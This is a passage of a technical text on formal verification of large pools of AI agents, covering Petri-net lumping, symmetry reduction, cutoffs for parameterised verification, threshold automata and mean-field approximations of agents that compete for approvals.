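If every enabled binding fires after an exponentially distributed delay, the state space becomes a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the probability of each possible next move depends only on the current marking. An analyst can then calculate how often approvals are in use, as well as whether the pool can run out of them.

*Lumping* groups the markings in this chain into classes. It is exact if, for any two classes A and B, every marking in A has the same total rate of moving into B. This condition holds when agents have the same template and the same rates.

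Take two agents with one approval, and suppose that each enabled move occurs at a rate of once an hour. The eight markings form five classes:

| Class | Markings | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Both idle | 1 | 1/15 |
| One idle, one waiting | 2 | 4/15 |
| Both waiting | 1 | 2/15 |
| One idle, one acting | 2 | 2/15 |
| One waiting, one acting | 2 | 6/15 |

The shares follow from equations that balance the flow into and out of each class. For example, the pool leaves "both idle" at rate 2, because either agent may make a request, and enters it only from "one idle, one acting", at rate 1, so the first share is half the second. Altogether, the approval is in use 8/15 of the time.

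Results for individual agents are still recoverable. *Stochastic Well-formed Petri nets* includes a final step that converts class probabilities back into probabilities of single markings. In this example, equivalent markings are equally probable, so each class's probability is divided equally among its markings. The last two classes each contain two markings, and agent 1 is acting in one marking of each class, so it acts 1/15 + 3/15 = 4/15 of the time.

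If one agent works more slowly than the others, exact lumping has to keep it separate. The same chapter describes a 1993 method for agents that have the same moves but different rates. The method keeps these agents in one group while building the symbolic graph, but it produces bounds instead of exact probabilities.

### Following one agent among many

Like the counted net, the 30-node graph cannot show whether every waiting agent eventually acts.

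The analyst can fix this by putting agent 7 in its own static subclass and letting the software group the other nine. If agent 7 is idle, the other nine share two approvals and have 27 classes, and the same is true if it is waiting. If agent 7 is acting, the others share the one remaining approval and have 19 classes. The total is 27 + 27 + 19 = 73, or 8N − 7 for a larger pool of N agents with two approvals. Because the agents are interchangeable, a proof for agent 7 covers all of them. A property that relates two agents, such as "agent 3 never acts before agent 7", requires keeping both separate, which gives 173 classes.

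The table compares the number of nodes in the graph for different choices of what to keep.

| Agents | Every name | Positions on a two-way ring | One agent's name | Totals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17,664 | 986 | 73 | 30 |
| 20 | 61,341,696 | 1,538,692 | 153 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 307 digits | 303 digits | 7,993 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 9,039 digits | 9,035 digits | 239,993 | 90,000 |

An ordinary computer can easily follow one agent in a pool of 30,000, but preserving a ring is harder because the number of symmetries grows only in proportion to the number of agents. With 16 GB for a bare table of markings, using the ring's symmetries raises the limit only from 24 agents to about 29.

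In the 73-node graph, agent 7 can starve, as in the replicated net. Assuming strong fairness for agent 7's *start* alone rules this out.

Without that assumption, the counterexample includes a loop in which other agents keep taking the approvals. The program turns this counterexample into a run that an engineer can replay by starting from the initial marking and choosing a particular agent at each step.

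Suppose agents 2 and 3 are acting when the loop begins. Agent 2 finishes, and agent 1 requests and starts. The graph is back at the same node, but agents 1 and 3 are now acting, so the named run has not returned to the same marking. Swapping the names 1 and 2 turns the old marking into the new one. The program applies this swap to the steps of the loop and runs it again: agent 1 finishes, and agent 2 requests and starts. The run is now back at its starting marking, so it can repeat forever. Some relabellings take more rounds to restore the original names, but with nine interchangeable agents it never takes more than 20.

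The program could have chosen any of the other agents, so agent 2 is not necessarily at fault because it appears in the run. An engineer comparing the run with a log should look for any agent that keeps waiting while others take turns, whichever numbers the agents have.

### Recording events instead of markings

Symmetry reduction does not remove the repetition that comes from ordering independent events. If ten agents each make one independent request, the order makes no difference, but an ordinary search visits all 1,024 combinations of made and unmade requests. A *finite prefix* records each request as an event and leaves unrelated events unordered, so it needs only ten events. The prefix is complete if it contains enough events to determine every reachable marking. Researchers call the full record of events an "unfolding" of the net, but they also use that word for the expansion of a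 coloured net into a place/transition net.

An ordinary prefix has a separate event for each binding. *Taking Complete Finite Prefixes To High Level, Symbolically* introduces prefixes in which one symbolic event covers many bindings. Each event has a formula describing which colours are possible, and a solver checks that the formulas along a run are compatible. The paper tests both kinds of prefix on four families of nets, using the same desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

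The symbolic version did best when a transition could choose freely among many values. One family represents the code-guessing game Mastermind. With two guesses, a code of length three and five colours, the ordinary prefix had 432,060 events and took 111 seconds to compute. The symbolic prefix had six events and took about an eighth of a second, and took no longer with 1,000 colours. With the original game's 12 guesses, code of length four and six colours, the symbolic version took a minute, while the ordinary one did not finish within two minutes.

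The result was the opposite for puzzles about pouring water between buckets. With buckets of 12, 21 and 27 units and a target of 8, both prefixes had 2,444 events, but the ordinary version took one second and the symbolic version took 88 minutes. Pouring has a predetermined result, so each transition can fire in at most one binding from any reachable marking. The paper calls such nets *mode-deterministic*. They give symbolic events no bindings to combine, so the solver only adds work.

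A third family, about ferrying hobbits and orcs across a river, gave mixed results. With two seats in the boat, the symbolic version ran out of time at 13 of each creature, while the ordinary version handled up to 33. With six or more seats, the symbolic version was faster for every population size. These results suggest checking, before choosing a method, how many bindings of the same transition can typically fire from one marking.

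The symbolic method doesn't apply to the folded form of the approval pool, because it requires every place to hold at most one token and Idle starts with all N agents. The method is better suited to a few agents that choose among many data values than to many agents with simple states.

### Removing data from timed agents

Real agents also have deadlines and store data, and both add states that symmetry reduction may not remove. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) reduce such models by removing variables from the agents' templates before building any joint state space (*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*).

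For each location in the template, their program estimates which values the removed variable could have. It then replaces each move that depends on the variable with one version for each of those values. The smaller model can therefore do everything the original can, and possibly more. If a property holds in every run of the smaller model, it also holds in every run of the original, but a counterexample in the smaller model may not match any run of the original. A counterexample in the quotient graph is always genuine, because every path in that graph corresponds to a real run.

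Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model of Estonian elections. Voters register to vote by post, online or on paper, each within its own time limits, and a coercer may punish them for how they vote or for voting at all. The researchers used Uppaal, a model checker that handles clocks, to check the original model and three reduced ones on a machine with 32 GB of memory. One property they checked was that a voter can avoid punishment only by abstaining.

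The first reduction removed the authority's vote tally and its count of participants. This left the reported number of states unchanged, probably because both totals can be computed from other information in the model. The second also removed each voter's chosen way of voting. The third removed the remaining vote and punishment data for every voter except one, much as a model of the pool can keep the details of agent 7 and simplify the other agents.

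With four voters, three candidates and no re-voting, the original model had 79 million states and took 369 seconds. The third reduction had about 400,000 states and took five seconds. The original model ran out of memory at five voters. The third reduction reached seven voters with one candidate, where it had 64 million states and took about 14 minutes, but failed with two candidates.

Seven voters is far fewer than a pool of thousands. The original model grew about fiftyfold with each extra voter, and the third reduction still grew about tenfold because it did not merge the remaining voters into counts. The method also depends on choosing the right variables, which Kim and colleagues leave to someone who knows the system.

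Finding a violation can be much easier than proving that none exists. When voters could vote again, Uppaal always found a counterexample to the abstention property in less than a second.

### What current programs can handle

The Model Checking Contest tests programs on a broad collection of nets. The latest edition had 147 models in 1,953 versions of different sizes (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, *Results for 2026*, 2026). Programs had 16 GB of memory and 30 or 60 minutes for each run.

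In the state-space category, programs must compute four values per version, including the number of markings. The most successful program, tedd, supplied 5,490 of the 7,812 values, or about 70 per cent. More limited questions were easier. ITS-Tools found 96 per cent of the requested upper bounds on tokens. Tapaal answered 96 per cent of the questions about whether a given condition is reachable, but 74 per cent of those written in the branching-time logic CTL, which can express what remains possible after each choice. These figures combine coloured and ordinary nets.

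The programs competing in the Model Checking Contest (2025) relied on decision diagrams, unfolding, explicit search and simplification of the net, among other methods. None reported using symmetry reduction. Decision diagrams can count the elements of sets far too large to list. The contest's analysis software cannot represent numbers above about 10^4932 and displays any larger state space as infinite. It would display the state space of the pool of 30,000 agents this way.

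The sizes of the contest's models also vary greatly with the way agents interact. In Hillah's *SharedMemory* (Model Checking Contest, 2011), identical processors compete for access to one another's memory, much as agents compete for approvals. Its proposed versions have 5 to 50,000 processors. The contest's *Peterson*, which models an algorithm that lets processes take turns in a critical section, has versions only for N from 2 to 7. Its coloured net is small, with 11 places and 14 transitions, but the processes have to compare identities and keep track of whose turn it is. Both ranges are sizes proposed for testing, and a program may fail on the larger ones.

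## Proving a property for every number of agents

An exhaustive search of a pool of ten agents doesn't prove anything about a pool of eleven. *Parameterised verification* means proving a property for every population size at once. If S(N) is the system that N copies of a template form, and φ is the property, the question is whether

S(N) satisfies φ for every N ≥ 1.

Each S(N) may be finite, but there are infinitely many of them. If φ fails at some size, an analyst who checks the system with one agent, then two, then three, and so on will eventually find the failure, given enough time and memory. If φ never fails, the checks go on forever without proving that φ holds at every size.

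### Why no algorithm can always answer

Determining whether a property holds for every number of agents is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every template and every property. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute this result to Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen, who published it in 1986.

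No algorithm can solve parameterised verification in general, because a large enough population of agents can simulate a computer. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. Suppose N agents stand in a row and each stores the symbol on one square. One agent also holds the machine's current instruction and passes it left or right as the machine moves. Each agent needs only finitely many states, and the row imitates the machine until the machine needs more than N squares. So some population reaches the state "halted" if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm for parameterised verification could therefore determine whether any given machine halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

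Even very limited communication can make it undecidable whether a property holds for every number of agents. Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) note in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* that this is already the case for finite-state agents that pass a token round a ring, if the token can carry one of two values.

Undecidability doesn't rule out a proof for a particular template. For example, the approval pool's invariants imply that no more than K agents act at once, whatever N is. But a program that always decides whether a property holds for every N is possible only if the agents come from a more restricted class.

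### Why anonymous agents are easier

The tape works only because each agent has fixed neighbours. If agents are anonymous and any two can interact, a marking only needs to record how many agents are in each state, as in the counted net. Adding tokens to a marking of that net never disables a transition. This property, *monotonicity*, lets a program search backwards from an error for all population sizes at once.

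Suppose the pool has two approvals and the error is that three agents act at once. Every marking with at least three tokens in Acting is an error, so one minimal marking, with three tokens in Acting and none elsewhere, represents the whole infinite set. The program looks for the smallest markings that lead into this set in one firing. The transition *start* leads there from a marking with one agent waiting, two acting and one free approval. Another step back gives either two agents waiting, one acting and two free approvals, or one idle, two acting and one free approval.

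The search ends with ten minimal markings. In each, the acting agents and free approvals add up to three. The pool starts with no acting agents and two free approvals, so no initial marking contains any of the ten, however many idle agents it has. The error is therefore unreachable for every N. Such a search always ends, because any infinite sequence of markings with a fixed list of places includes a marking that is no larger in any place than some later marking.

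Jaber and colleagues show that the method also works for richer interactions. In a *rendezvous*, two agents change state together, for example when one endorses the other's request. In a *broadcast*, one agent acts and all the others react, for example to a shutdown signal. Their model generalises both by letting any fixed number of agents lead a step while the rest react according to their current states. For this model, a program can decide whether any population can bring a given number of agents into a given state.

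A move that requires *some* agent to be in a certain state causes no difficulty, because extra agents cannot make the condition false. Conditions on *all* agents need more care. For example, if a software update can begin only when all agents have stopped acting, adding one that is still acting prevents the update. Even safety properties are undecidable when a model combines broadcasts with unrestricted conditions on all agents.

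Jaber and colleagues restore decidability by restricting the template. Roughly, if the agents that lead a step move into states that a later condition allows, the others must also move into those states or be able to reach them on their own. In one example, smoke detectors broadcast an alarm and then choose at most two of them to call the fire department. They can start choosing only when every detector is ready. The template meets the restriction because all the detectors move from one round to the next together.

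### Building the tree for the approval pool

A program can also search forwards to decide *coverability*, which is whether a net can reach a marking with at least a given number of tokens in each place. In 1969 Richard Karp and Raymond Miller published a method that does this with a finite tree, even when the net can reach infinitely many markings. The tree uses the symbol ω for a number of tokens that has no upper limit. Adding or removing one token leaves ω unchanged.

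To cover every population size, the analyst starts the counted pool with ω idle agents. With two approvals, and the places in the order Idle, Waiting, Acting, Approvals, the tree grows as follows:

1. The root is (ω, 0, 0, 2). Only *request* can fire, which gives (ω, 1, 0, 2). This marking has at least as many tokens in every place as the root and more in Waiting, so repeated requests can raise Waiting without limit. The method therefore replaces the 1 with ω, giving (ω, ω, 0, 2).
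2. Firing *start* gives (ω, ω, 1, 1). Acting has grown but Approvals has shrunk, so the pool cannot repeat this step forever, and no new ω appears.
3. Firing *start* again gives (ω, ω, 2, 0). With no free approval, *start* can no longer fire.
4. Every other firing produces a marking that already occurs on the same branch, so the branch ends there.

The finished tree has nine nodes but only four different markings. The largest number in Acting is 2, so no pool with two approvals ever has three agents acting, whether it has ten agents or 30,000. For K approvals, the tree has 3K + 3 nodes, and the largest number in Acting is K.

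The invariants gave this limit with less work, and they hold for every K as well as every N, whereas each K requires a new tree. The tree is more useful when the state equation is too weak to prove the property, as in the net where only a reviewer can appoint another reviewer. If all agents start as ordinary, the tree for that net has a single node, with ω ordinary agents and no reviewers.

However, a deadlock may not show up in the tree. In the variant where agents collect two approvals one at a time, again with K = 2, the tree contains a marking with ω agents idle, ω waiting, two holding one approval each, and no tokens in Acting or Approvals. An idle agent can still make a request, so the tree has no dead end there. But in a real pool, the idle agents eventually run out and everything stops.

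Finding the deadlock directly requires checking whether certain places can be empty. This is a *reachability* question, which concerns an exact marking rather than a minimum number of tokens. Sometimes an easier question is enough. In this variant, no agent can ever act again once Holding contains K tokens, so the analyst can instead check whether Holding can contain at least K tokens, which is a coverability question.

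### "At least one" and "exactly one"

Deciding reachability can take far more time and memory than deciding coverability. Roupin (2026), in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, gives the known results for vector addition systems with states, which are equivalent to Petri nets for this purpose. Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the net. Reachability is Ackermann-complete, so in the worst case the time and memory it needs grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)). The Karp–Miller tree can also become that large, so building it isn't always the most efficient way to decide coverability.

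Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020), in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols Is Easy*, describe a similar gap for anonymous agents that meet in pairs. A program can decide in polynomial time whether some population can put at least one agent into a given state. Deciding whether some population can put *exactly* one agent there, such as whether a pool can end up with exactly one orchestrator, is as hard as Petri-net reachability.

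For a fixed number N of these agents, most questions are PSPACE-complete: the memory needed grows only polynomially, but known algorithms may take exponential time. Answering a question for every N can therefore be easier than answering it for one N. When N is not fixed, a program can add agents wherever a run needs them, without checking whether a limited number would be enough.

### Cutoffs, and properties that have none

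A *cutoff* reduces the infinitely many checks to a finite number. It is a population size c such that, for every N ≥ c,

S(N) satisfies φ if and only if S(c) satisfies φ.

The analyst checks c agents and, if the real system might have fewer, each smaller size as well.

In the variant where each action needs two approvals and K approvals are available, the cutoff for freedom from deadlock is K, because a pool of K agents can deadlock and so can every larger one. If K is ten, checks of two, five and nine agents would all succeed, but every pool of ten or more can deadlock.

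Horn and Sangnier (2020) note in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* that many systems have no cutoff even for basic properties. For example, if agents can finish their work only in pairs, they can all finish when the number of agents N is even, but one is left over when N is odd, however large N becomes.

### Four cutoffs for a token ring

In 1995, E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved a well-known set of cutoffs for a ring of identical agents that pass a single token in one direction. The token could be an approval that lets its holder act. The cutoff depends on how many agents the property mentions and whether they are neighbours.

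| Agents in the property | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent x | If x makes a request, it eventually acts | 2 |
| Any x and its successor | After x has acted, it does not act again before next(x) has held the token | 3 |
| Any two different agents x and y | x and y never act at once | 4 |
| Any x, its successor and another agent y | After x gives up the token, y does not act before next(x) has held it | 5 |

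Each cutoff is the size of a small ring containing the agents that the property mentions, plus one agent for each gap between them. Other agents can sit between x and y on either side of the ring, so a property about x and y has two gaps and a cutoff of four. One agent per gap is enough because it can keep the token for as long as a whole row of agents would have kept it.

This works only if the property doesn't count steps, because the token takes more steps to go around a longer ring. The token must also carry no data, because adding a yes-or-no value can turn a problem with a cutoff of four into the undecidable one that Jaber and colleagues mention.

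*Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) uses cutoffs to construct templates as well as check them. One specification requires that no two agents have a grant at the same time and that every request eventually leads to a grant. In a token ring, a template that meets this specification with four agents also meets it with any larger number, so a program can search for a template that works with four agents.

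### Robots that know about one another

Kouvaros and Lomuscio obtain even smaller cutoffs for agents that have little influence on one another. These agents move either one at a time, in *asynchronous* actions, or all together, in *synchronous* actions, which require every agent to be ready. They cannot meet in pairs or compete for a shared resource.

The properties can describe what agents know as well as what they do. An agent *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state of the whole system compatible with the agent's own current state. Each formula begins with "for all different agents i, j, …", so the same formula applies to every population size. Formulas describe what happens on all possible runs. They cannot use the phrase "at the next step", because it would allow them to count the agents and make the problem undecidable.

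For this class, the smallest cutoff is the number of agent variables in the formula. Suppose the formula has two variables. Deleting every agent except agents 1 and 2 from a run with more agents leaves a valid two-agent run, because neither relied on the others. Conversely, any number of extra agents can join a two-agent run by copying each move of agent 1. They are ready for a synchronous action whenever agent 1 is, so they never block it.

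Kouvaros and Lomuscio apply the theorem to robots that move forward along separate tracks. Each robot's sensor may be wrong by one position, and the robot stops when its sensor shows 3 or more. It should stop in the goal region, at positions 2 to 4, and never at position 0 or 1. The robots that have not stopped must all reach a position before any of them moves to the next.

The property "a robot that enters the goal region never leaves it" has one variable, so checking one robot is enough. Checking two robots is enough to prove that a stopped robot knows that every other robot is in the goal region. But it doesn't know that every other robot has stopped, because another robot at the same position may have a lower sensor reading.

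Kouvaros and Lomuscio extended the model checker MCMAS to count the variables and build a system of the right size. The extended version took less than a tenth of a second to build a system of two robots, with 201 states, and check the property about knowing that the others are in the goal region. Ordinary MCMAS took 18 seconds for 30 robots, with about 1.3 × 10^27 states, and 868 seconds for 60. It could not finish building the model for 90 robots within an hour, and each of its checks covers only the number of robots in the model.

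The approval pool is outside this class because agents take approvals from one another, and counting a property's variables would give the wrong answer. The property "every waiting agent eventually acts" has one variable. With two approvals in the pool, a single agent can always act if it eventually takes an approval that remains free, but one of three agents can starve, as the replicated net showed.

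### An error that needs 16 copies

Jaber and colleagues construct a template that shows that small tests can mislead. In the first step, one agent enters a cycle of three states and all the others enter a cycle of five. In each later step, one agent in the longer cycle starts the step and then drops out permanently, while every other agent moves forward one state. An agent reaches the error state only if both cycles have an agent in their last state at the same time.

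The agent in the short cycle is in the last state after 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14 steps, and the agents in the long cycle are there after 4, 9 or 14, so they are first there together after 14 steps. The run needs one agent to start it, 14 to start the steps and another to trigger the error. No agent can do more than one of these jobs, so the error needs 16 agents. Every population from 1 to 15 passes an exhaustive check, and every population of 16 or more can fail.

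If p and q have no common factor, the same construction with cycles of p and q states needs pq + 1 copies. For example, cycles of 97 and 101 states would need 9,798 copies. For broadcast protocols in general, cutoffs can grow faster with the size of the template than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Jaber and colleagues also identify conditions that guarantee a small cutoff. The simplest is that no path to the error depends on another agent being in a particular state. A program can check all the conditions on the template alone, in polynomial time. For example, checking three smoke detectors is enough to show that three detectors never report the same fire in a system of any size. Seven models, including a lock service, a key-value store and a landing protocol for small aircraft, have cutoffs between two and five, and the slowest check took 17.1 seconds. Without cutoffs, checks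 of more than nine processes all exceeded the 30-minute limit.

### Asking a program whether a cutoff exists

Most work on cutoffs proves one theorem for a whole class of systems. Horn and Sangnier instead use a program to determine whether a particular protocol has a cutoff. Their agents are anonymous and meet in pairs, and one leader with its own template may join them. A cutoff here is a number B such that every population of B or more agents has at least one run that takes all of them from the initial state to the final state, though other runs may fail.

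Without a leader, a cutoff exists exactly when, for some n, populations of n and n + 1 agents can both finish. Then n² is a cutoff, because any larger population can divide into groups of n and n + 1 that finish separately. For example, if three agents can finish and so can four, then ten can finish as 3 + 3 + 4 and eleven as 3 + 4 + 4.

Horn and Sangnier proved that the problem is decidable, and Balasubramanian and colleagues later found its cost much more precisely:

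| | Any pairwise meetings | Symmetric meetings |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | P-complete: polynomial time | In NC: very fast on parallel computers |
| One leader | As hard as Petri-net reachability | NP-complete: no polynomial-time algorithm known |

Meetings are symmetric if an agent that can request a meeting can also accept one from the same state, with the same effect. The faster method for protocols without a leader first lets transitions fire a fractional number of times, which makes the problem much easier. Multiplying the population by a large enough number then turns a fractional solution into an actual run. That number can be exponential in the size of the protocol, and so can the cutoff.

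The table implies that ten thousand identical AI workers can be easier to analyse than the same workers with one orchestrator in charge, because the orchestrator can count and sequence the workers' moves in ways that anonymous workers cannot.

### Searching with formulas instead of cutoffs

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) avoids cutoffs by representing infinite sets of states as logical formulas. For example, the formula "two different agents are in the restricted area" covers every population size. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether such a formula has a solution. The search starts with a formula for the unsafe states and repeatedly computes a formula for the states one step earlier. It stops when it reaches an initial state or finds no new states.

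The conditions on an action can refer to the states of other agents and to background facts that nobody knows in advance. In one example, robots attacking a position defended by a cannon have to pass through one of two waypoints, and snow may block some of the paths. The cannon can close one waypoint with a pulse and fire at the other. If a shot is certain to hit only one robot there, two robots that arrive together may get past. For AI agents, the unknown facts could be which of them have permission to use a tool.

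If the search finishes, its answer is correct for every number of agents, but it may never finish. Felli and colleagues give a condition, called *locality*, on how the action conditions and the unsafe states are written. When this condition holds, the search is guaranteed to finish, though not necessarily quickly. A web tool called SAFE translates the agent templates into the input language of MCMT, an existing model checker.

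### Shared counters

Roupin studies agents that share counters, which they can increase, decrease or test for zero. In general, it is undecidable whether some population can bring an agent into a final state. If the agents cannot test for zero, a program can decide this in polynomial time. If they can test for zero but share only one counter, the program needs only logarithmic memory. Whether *all* agents can end in the final state is also undecidable in general, but a program can decide it in polynomial time under either restriction.

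When there are no tests for zero, the method relies on the unlimited supply of agents. If an agent can increase a counter without first decreasing one, enough copies of that agent can make the counter as large as needed. The program can then ignore that counter and look for another that has become easy to increase. With k counters, it repeats this at most k times.

Roupin's polynomial-time result assumes that every counter starts at zero, so it does not cover a pool that starts with K free approvals, even though the pool resembles such a counter. If a counter started at even one, the first agent to take that unit could behave differently from all the others, and the complexity could rise to that of ordinary vector addition systems. Adding a step in which an agent creates the K approvals would not help, because every agent could take that step, and ten agents could create 10K approvals.

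### Votes, faults and rounds

Agents that approve actions by voting need a different type of model, because the number of votes required usually depends on the number of agents, N. In the weak consensus algorithm, each agent votes 0 or 1 and accepts a value that receives at least N − t votes, where t is the maximum number of faulty agents. Faulty agents may send different votes to different recipients. The algorithm requires N > 3t.

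Simple arithmetic shows that correct agents never accept opposite values. Let f ≤ t be the actual number of faulty agents. Each accepted value needs at least N − t − f votes from correct agents, who vote only once. If correct agents accepted both values, this would require

2(N − t − f) ≤ N − f,

and therefore N ≤ 2t + f ≤ 3t, which contradicts N > 3t. With ten agents, three of them faulty, accepting both values would take eight correct votes, and there are only seven. With nine agents the six correct votes can split evenly, and the faulty agents can then persuade two correct agents to accept opposite values.

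*Threshold automata* are templates whose moves depend on limits of this kind. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) extends them with joint steps, which all agents take together. An analyst can verify weak consensus separately, then replace it with a joint step in the model of a larger algorithm. The extension makes it undecidable in general whether an agent can reach a given state. The program therefore checks only runs with a limited number of joint steps, and its result is a complete proof only if the algorithm can never exceed that number.

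Many voting algorithms repeat their steps in numbered rounds, and some agents may be several rounds ahead of others. Both N and the round numbers can grow without limit. Bertrand, Ghorpade and Rubin (2026), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems*, prove that verifying such systems for every N is undecidable, although it is decidable for a fixed N.

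Bertrand and colleagues translate each algorithm into a system with finitely many counters, such that a property holds for the algorithm exactly when it holds for the counter system. Checking the counter system is still undecidable, so the model checker nuXmv may not finish, but it verified three consensus algorithms and the leader election of Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. The verified properties included agreement for the consensus algorithms and at most one leader per round for Raft.

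These case studies do not involve language-model agents. Letting a faulty agent send any message reasonably represents an AI agent with a compromised account. The limit on the number of faulty agents is harder to justify, because agents that share a language model can all make the same mistake. Ten copies that follow the same malicious instruction count as ten faults, and a voting rule based on N > 3t does not protect against them if t is less than ten.

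### Checking a claim about "any number of agents"

When a developer claims that a platform is safe for any number of agents, an assessor should first find out which class of models the supporting proof covers and whether the platform belongs to it. For instance, a theorem about anonymous workers does not automatically cover an orchestrator, a shared stock of approvals or a rule that compares identities. The assessor should also check which numbers can vary in the proof. A Karp–Miller tree for two approvals covers every number of agents, but it doesn't show what happens if an administrator adds a third approval.

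The topology and message contents assumed in the proof have to match those of the real system. A cutoff of four for a token ring does not apply if agents can also communicate through a shared file, or if the token carries an instruction.

The assessor then needs to know the exact property. "No more than K agents act" does not imply that the agents avoid deadlock, and a proof that every agent *can* finish does not show that every agent *will*. A cutoff for one of these properties may be too small for another, even for the same template.

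Finally, the assessor should ask whether the developer proved the cutoff or guessed it from repeated successful tests. A proved cutoff comes with a theorem, evidence that the template meets the theorem's conditions, and a check at the cutoff and at any smaller size the platform may run. Successful tests with 2 to 15 agents can't replace these, because the template that fails with 16 agents would pass them all.

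## Approximating a large population by proportions

The operator of an agent platform may want to know how many agents will be waiting for an approval at a typical moment. The operator can calculate this from the counted net, which records only how many agents are in each state, if its transitions have rates. But the number of markings still grows with the pool, reaching 18,011,001 for 10,000 agents and 2,000 approvals. A *mean-field approximation* replaces these markings with the proportion of agents in each state. A few differential equations describe how the proportions change over time, and the number of equations doesn't depend on N.

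### From counts to equations

Let i, w and a be the proportions of agents that are idle, waiting and acting, and let c be the number of free approvals divided by N. Suppose an idle agent makes a request at rate 1 per hour and an acting agent finishes at rate 4. A waiting agent finds an approval at rate 8c, which increases with the number of free approvals.

In a short time dt, the pool then makes about iN·dt requests, 8wcN·dt starts and 4aN·dt finishes. Dividing the resulting changes by N gives

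di/dt = 4a − i

dw/dt = i − 8wc

da/dt = 8wc − 4a.

The actual number of firings varies randomly around these averages. If the average number of requests is R, the typical deviation is about √R, which grows only as √N. Divided by N, this deviation shrinks as 1/√N, and the equations leave it out.

The same derivation works for any counted net. If m is the marking divided by N and r(m) lists the rate of each transition per agent, then

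dm/dt = C·r(m),

where C is the incidence matrix. The net's invariants therefore carry over. In the pool, i + w + a is always 1, and a + c always equals K/N, which here is 0.2.

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives i = 0.4, w = 0.5, a = 0.1 and c = 0.1. With 10,000 agents, about 5,000 are waiting and 1,000 are acting, while 1,000 approvals are free because agents take time to find them. To predict the effect of adding another 1,000 approvals, an operator only has to solve the equations again with a + c = 0.3. The proportion acting rises from 10 to 12.7 per cent.

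### What the limit theorem requires

Thomas Kurtz proved the classical limit theorem for Markov chains in 1970. Let M(t) be the marking of a pool of N agents at time t, and let m(t) be the solution of the equations from the same starting proportions. For every fixed time T and every margin ε > 0,

P(the gap between M(t)/N and m(t) exceeds ε at some time t ≤ T) → 0 as N → ∞.

When the proportions change, the rates must change by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. The rates must also depend only on the proportions, so that the functions in r(m) stay the same as N grows.

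*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) gives the general conditions for replacing a population with one representative agent and a distribution. The agents must be interchangeable, and no single agent may have much influence on the others. The population must also be large enough for *propagation of chaos*, which means that any few agents behave almost independently, given the population's distribution. With N agents, the error in the average of a fixed bounded quantity is then typically of order 1/√N.

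The approval pool can violate these conditions in several ways. If it keeps two approvals while N grows to 30,000, the ratio K/N approaches zero and the equations predict that nobody acts. That is nearly correct as a proportion, but it doesn't show whether two or three agents can act at once. If waiting agents start at rate 1 whenever any approval is free, the rate drops suddenly to zero when the last approval is taken, so the classical theorem doesn't apply. An orchestrator that assigns everyone's work affects the whole population even though it is only one agent in 30,000, so the analyst has to keep its state separate from the proportions.

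### Two states and a shared cause

A simpler population shows how much depends on independence. Suppose each agent starts acting at rate 1 and stops at rate 4, whatever the others do. The proportion acting follows

da/dt = (1 − a) − 4a = 1 − 5a,

so it settles at 0.2. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation around that value is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / N) = 0.4/√N,

which is 4 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.4 for 10,000.

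Now let any two agents' states have a correlation ρ. The variance of the proportion becomes

0.16 × [1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)].

The first term vanishes as N grows, but the second approaches 0.16ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the standard deviation can't fall below √0.008, or about 8.9 percentage points.

| Agents | Standard deviation if independent | With pairwise correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 9.8 points |
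| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 9.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 9.0 points |
| 30,000 | 0.2 points | 8.9 points |

The proportion of agents acting at once varies at least as much among 30,000 correlated agents as among 20 independent ones. Suppose the platform becomes overloaded when 30 per cent of its 10,000 agents act at once. If the agents are independent, that level is 25 standard deviations above the average and will practically never occur, but if they are correlated, it is only about one standard deviation above.

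Copies of one language model are not necessarily correlated. If each copy samples its answers independently, the population satisfies the theorem's conditions better than a mixture of different models would. Correlation arises from causes that affect many copies at the same time, such as a changed system prompt, an ambiguous instruction or a faulty tool. Suppose a daily change in the prompt makes every agent start at rate 0.5 on half of the days and at rate 1.63 on the others. About 11 per cent of agents act on the first kind of day and 29 per cent on the second, so the share on any day is about 9 percentage points from the average of 20 per cent. This variation produces the correlation of 0.05.

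Carmona and Laurière call such a cause *common noise*. The mean-field limit still exists, but it is random, because the agents remain correlated even in an infinite population. In the example, the analyst can solve the equations once for each kind of day and assign a probability to each solution. This works only if someone has identified the shared cause and knows how often it changes.

### When averaging leaves an error

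How much errors average out also depends on what information each agent receives. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaces each language-model agent in a simulated society with a *surrogate*, a statistical model with 2 to 12 parameters fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the language model's decisions. Any number of surrogates can run on a laptop. The main case is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to consume.

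Itkin fitted surrogate agents to a DeepSeek model's decisions and gave them an economic signal under three conditions: all agents saw the same signal, each agent misread it independently, or all agents in a community misread it in the same way. Itkin preregistered the prediction that the mean-field error would fall as 1/√N in the first two conditions, where N is the number of agents. In the third, the error would stop falling as N grew and would depend on the number of communities instead.

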